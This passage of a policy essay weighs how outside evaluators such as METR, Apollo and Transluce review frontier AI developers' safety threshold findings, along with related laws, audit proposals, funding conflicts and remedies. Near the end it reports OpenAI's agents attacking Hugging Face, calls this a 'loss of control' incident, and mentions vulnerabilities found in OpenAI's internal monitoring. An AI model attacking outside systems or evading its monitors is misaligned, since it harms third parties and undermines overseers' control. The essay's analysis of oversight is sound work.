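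A more basic gap, Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They will not review its threshold findings either. Transluce comes closest, since OpenAI intends to show it, in a follow-up early in 2027, how test results inform release decisions.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over information they shared in an outside collaboration, called the program a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their criticism. By late November OpenAI had taken a real first step but had not kept Altman's pledge.

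One of Apollo's terms shows how hard it is to write fair rules. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means that Apollo cannot report that "the advisory group wanted to wait" on one employee's word alone. Apollo can, however, say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so refusing has some downside for OpenAI.

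### Three ways to review one finding

An evaluator with good access still has to know what to decide. In the earlier example, 4 of 20 novices succeeded with ordinary references, and 7 of 20 succeeded when they also had a model. Suppose the developer concludes that the trial "found no significant uplift" and that its model has not crossed the threshold for meaningful help to novices. An outside reviewer could approach this conclusion in three ways.

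**Deciding afresh** means that the reviewer ignores the company's conclusion and works out independently whether the model has crossed the threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 35%, the reviewer would need about 270 novices, more than the 153 in the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported. That would take many months, by which time the company would probably have a newer model. The reviewer would also have to decide what "meaningful" means, and could be as wrong about that as the company. But only this approach can reveal that a well-argued finding is false, because it produces new evidence.

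A reviewer can **ask whether the reasons support the finding**, which is the approach closest to hard-look review. For example, the reviewer might see from the company's data that the trial was too small to rule out even a tripling of success rates. The reviewer would then reject "not crossed", but might accept "may have crossed". METR's review of Anthropic's February report was largely of this kind and took about seven weeks. This approach is much cheaper than a new trial, but it needs experts and depends on how complete the company's file is. The reviewer may also reject a finding that is true but poorly supported.

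A reviewer who checks only procedure confirms that the company ran the trial its framework called for, that the right people approved the finding, and that the company published it. A competent auditor with little knowledge of biology could do most of this in days. The finding would pass, since nobody skipped a step. Procedural checks are better at catching other faults, such as a chief executive who overruled the safety group without saying so, or a filter that was not running where the company said it was.

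For a threshold determination, the middle approach is usually the best use of a reviewer's effort. It tests the inference, which was the weakest part of the o3 and Opus 4.6 findings, without requiring the reviewer to repeat years of work. Safeguards also need the procedural check, because a sound argument about filters doesn't help if the filters are off. New tests make the most sense where the company's reasons have failed and a mistake would have serious consequences.

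METR already combines these approaches to some extent by giving one rating for a company's reasoning and another for METR's own agreement. Readers should look for both.

### What the laws require an auditor to check

A company can end voluntary access whenever it wants, so lawmakers have considered making audits compulsory. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Where a law holds a developer to its own published framework, as California's SB 53 does, an audit would naturally check whether the developer complied with that framework. Such an audit is mainly procedural. It would assess the merits of a threshold finding only if the framework committed the company to justifying its findings, as Anthropic's does, or if the law required the auditor to examine the basis for them.

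A yearly audit is also better for checking a company's procedures than its findings. Developers now release new models every few months, so an annual auditor would often be reviewing findings about a model the company had already replaced.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. An earlier draft required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement, so no auditor has to check a developer's procedures or its threshold findings.

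California legislators have considered two approaches. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. A certifier would judge whether a developer met its standards for managing risk. This goes beyond checking procedure, but the certifier would not rule on whether a given model had crossed a given threshold. Developers seeking the legal protection would look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also from 2025, would regulate auditors by making them register with the state and giving people a way to report misconduct. It would not require any developer to have an audit or specify what an auditor should decide.

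The only federal commitment to outside review is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, in a post quoted by ITPro, described its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". Under OpenAI's wording, a company could have its filters and monitoring tested without ever showing an outsider why it thought a model was below a threshold.

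### Proposals for better audits

Aidan Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework. They consider who could do this, what information the reviewer should see, what to publish, and how the results should affect development and release. For each question they offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options, so a company can start small. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage reputations.

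Their proposal would have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about compliance. But the reviewer would first have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of its rule and the literal one, and that choice would probably have decided the result. A compliance review therefore needs an agreed way to settle what an unclear rule means, or the company can secure a favorable result before the review starts by choosing its own interpretation.

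Miles Brundage and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors with deep, secure access to private information would verify companies' safety claims and evaluate their systems and practices against outside standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves audits of particular systems over a limited period. At the highest, auditors verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues propose the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

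The levels would indicate how confident an auditor can be, given what it was able to see. Readers now lack this information, and could easily think from the headlines that Apollo's four months at OpenAI and METR's open-ended access at Anthropic are equivalent, because both count as "embedded" evaluation. A level would not by itself show whether the auditor had examined a threshold finding, so an audit report should also state its subject and its standard of review.

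A third proposal comes from administrative law and concerns government agencies' own use of AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies have become hard to oversee partly because of the procedures meant to make them accountable. In his example, changing one number in a standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

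When an agency uses AI in a decision, Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" recording the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to the system would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new procedure. Courts would then practice "deference to audit", giving weight to an agency's use of AI because the agency had audited its tools against set standards, not merely because it is expert. An agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so oversight would take fewer resources than scrutinizing each decision afresh.

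Caputo does not propose this for developers' threshold findings, but two of his ideas would be useful there. A record of versions would show which model an audit covered, and a rule about material changes would determine when the audit had expired. Deference is harder to transfer, because an agency with a poor audit still has to answer to a judge, while a developer that picked a weak auditor could ask the public to defer to the result.

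### Who pays, who chooses and who can do the work

METR does not accept compensation for its work with AI companies, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it free access to models. In August, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could raise that much. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

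Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with that standard. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it is paid to help businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want the public to trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". One solution would be a levy on all developers, distributed by a body that none of them controls.

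METR works inside both companies, and much of its work requires their cooperation, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them regardless of how it is funded. Gyges adds that METR is too close to the people it examines. He quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a center that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

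METR's social ties to Anthropic are a real weakness, but it has published criticism that a captured reviewer would hardly have written. In May it said that Anthropic's reasoning did not support the company's conclusion, and in November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company claimed not to have crossed. Readers still cannot tell whether friendship softened any of METR's criticism, so a second reviewer from outside the same social circle would be valuable even if METR is entirely fair.

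The companies also choose their reviewers. Clients hire their own auditors in accounting too, but that field has professional rules, regulators and many competing firms. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help with individual reviewers' conflicts of interest but don't stop a company from passing over an organization that was too critical last time.

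Control over publication varies as much as access. In June, before the new arrangements, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Such a note is valuable because readers then know that METR may not have chosen to leave a problem out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a badly reasoned threshold finding, since publishing that criticism doesn't help attackers and people are using the model in the meantime.

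Very few people can do outside reviews of AI systems. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterward that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

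Six people inside Anthropic will face a similarly large volume of documents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners works against it, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. He sells security services, but he is right about the difference in numbers. A small team cannot vouch for material it had no time to read, but it can still find serious faults if it chooses its targets well. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

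More reviewers would also mean more people with access to secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The companies therefore have some reason to worry about leaks, but secure rooms and company laptops address that worry better than keeping evaluators out.

### After an adverse review

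When the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's reasons in 1983, the agency had to reconsider the airbag rule. Anthropic faced no such requirement when METR concluded in May 2026 that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's finding stood, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on sale. After METR's November review, a co-founder of Anthropic promised a new report on the company's progress, which is a good response but was voluntary.

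No embedded evaluator at either company has announced a power to delay a release or to send a finding back for better justification, though evaluators can publish or leave. Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. But Anthropic advertises its safety record, so ending the arrangement after a critical report would be embarrassing. That gives it some reason not to, but less when the fault is technical and few readers understand it.

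An evaluator with the power to halt releases would be answerable to nobody, and a company that had to grant this power would take even more care to choose a lenient evaluator. American courts have a milder remedy that would transfer better. They sometimes return a decision to an agency but leave it in force meanwhile, depending on how serious the fault is and how disruptive setting the decision aside would be.

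A developer could promise something similar in advance. If a reviewer found that the developer's reasons did not support a finding of "not crossed", the developer would have, say, 30 days to change the finding, publish better reasons, or explain why the reviewer was mistaken. Until then it would treat the threshold as possibly crossed. This would have required almost nothing extra for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already applied the security that a crossing required. For a model near OpenAI's Critical threshold, it could mean halting development for a month because a few outsiders found the reasons inadequate. OpenAI would probably refuse that, but a narrower promise to answer in public within 30 days would still be better than the present arrangement.

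Stronger remedies have to come from governments, because a court, unlike an evaluator, can compel a company to hand over documents and obey an order. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. But lawsuits may make companies more guarded, since an evaluator's candid report could become evidence against the company that let the evaluator in. A legislature that wants both honest reviews and effective penalties will have to decide how far prosecutors may use evaluators' findings.
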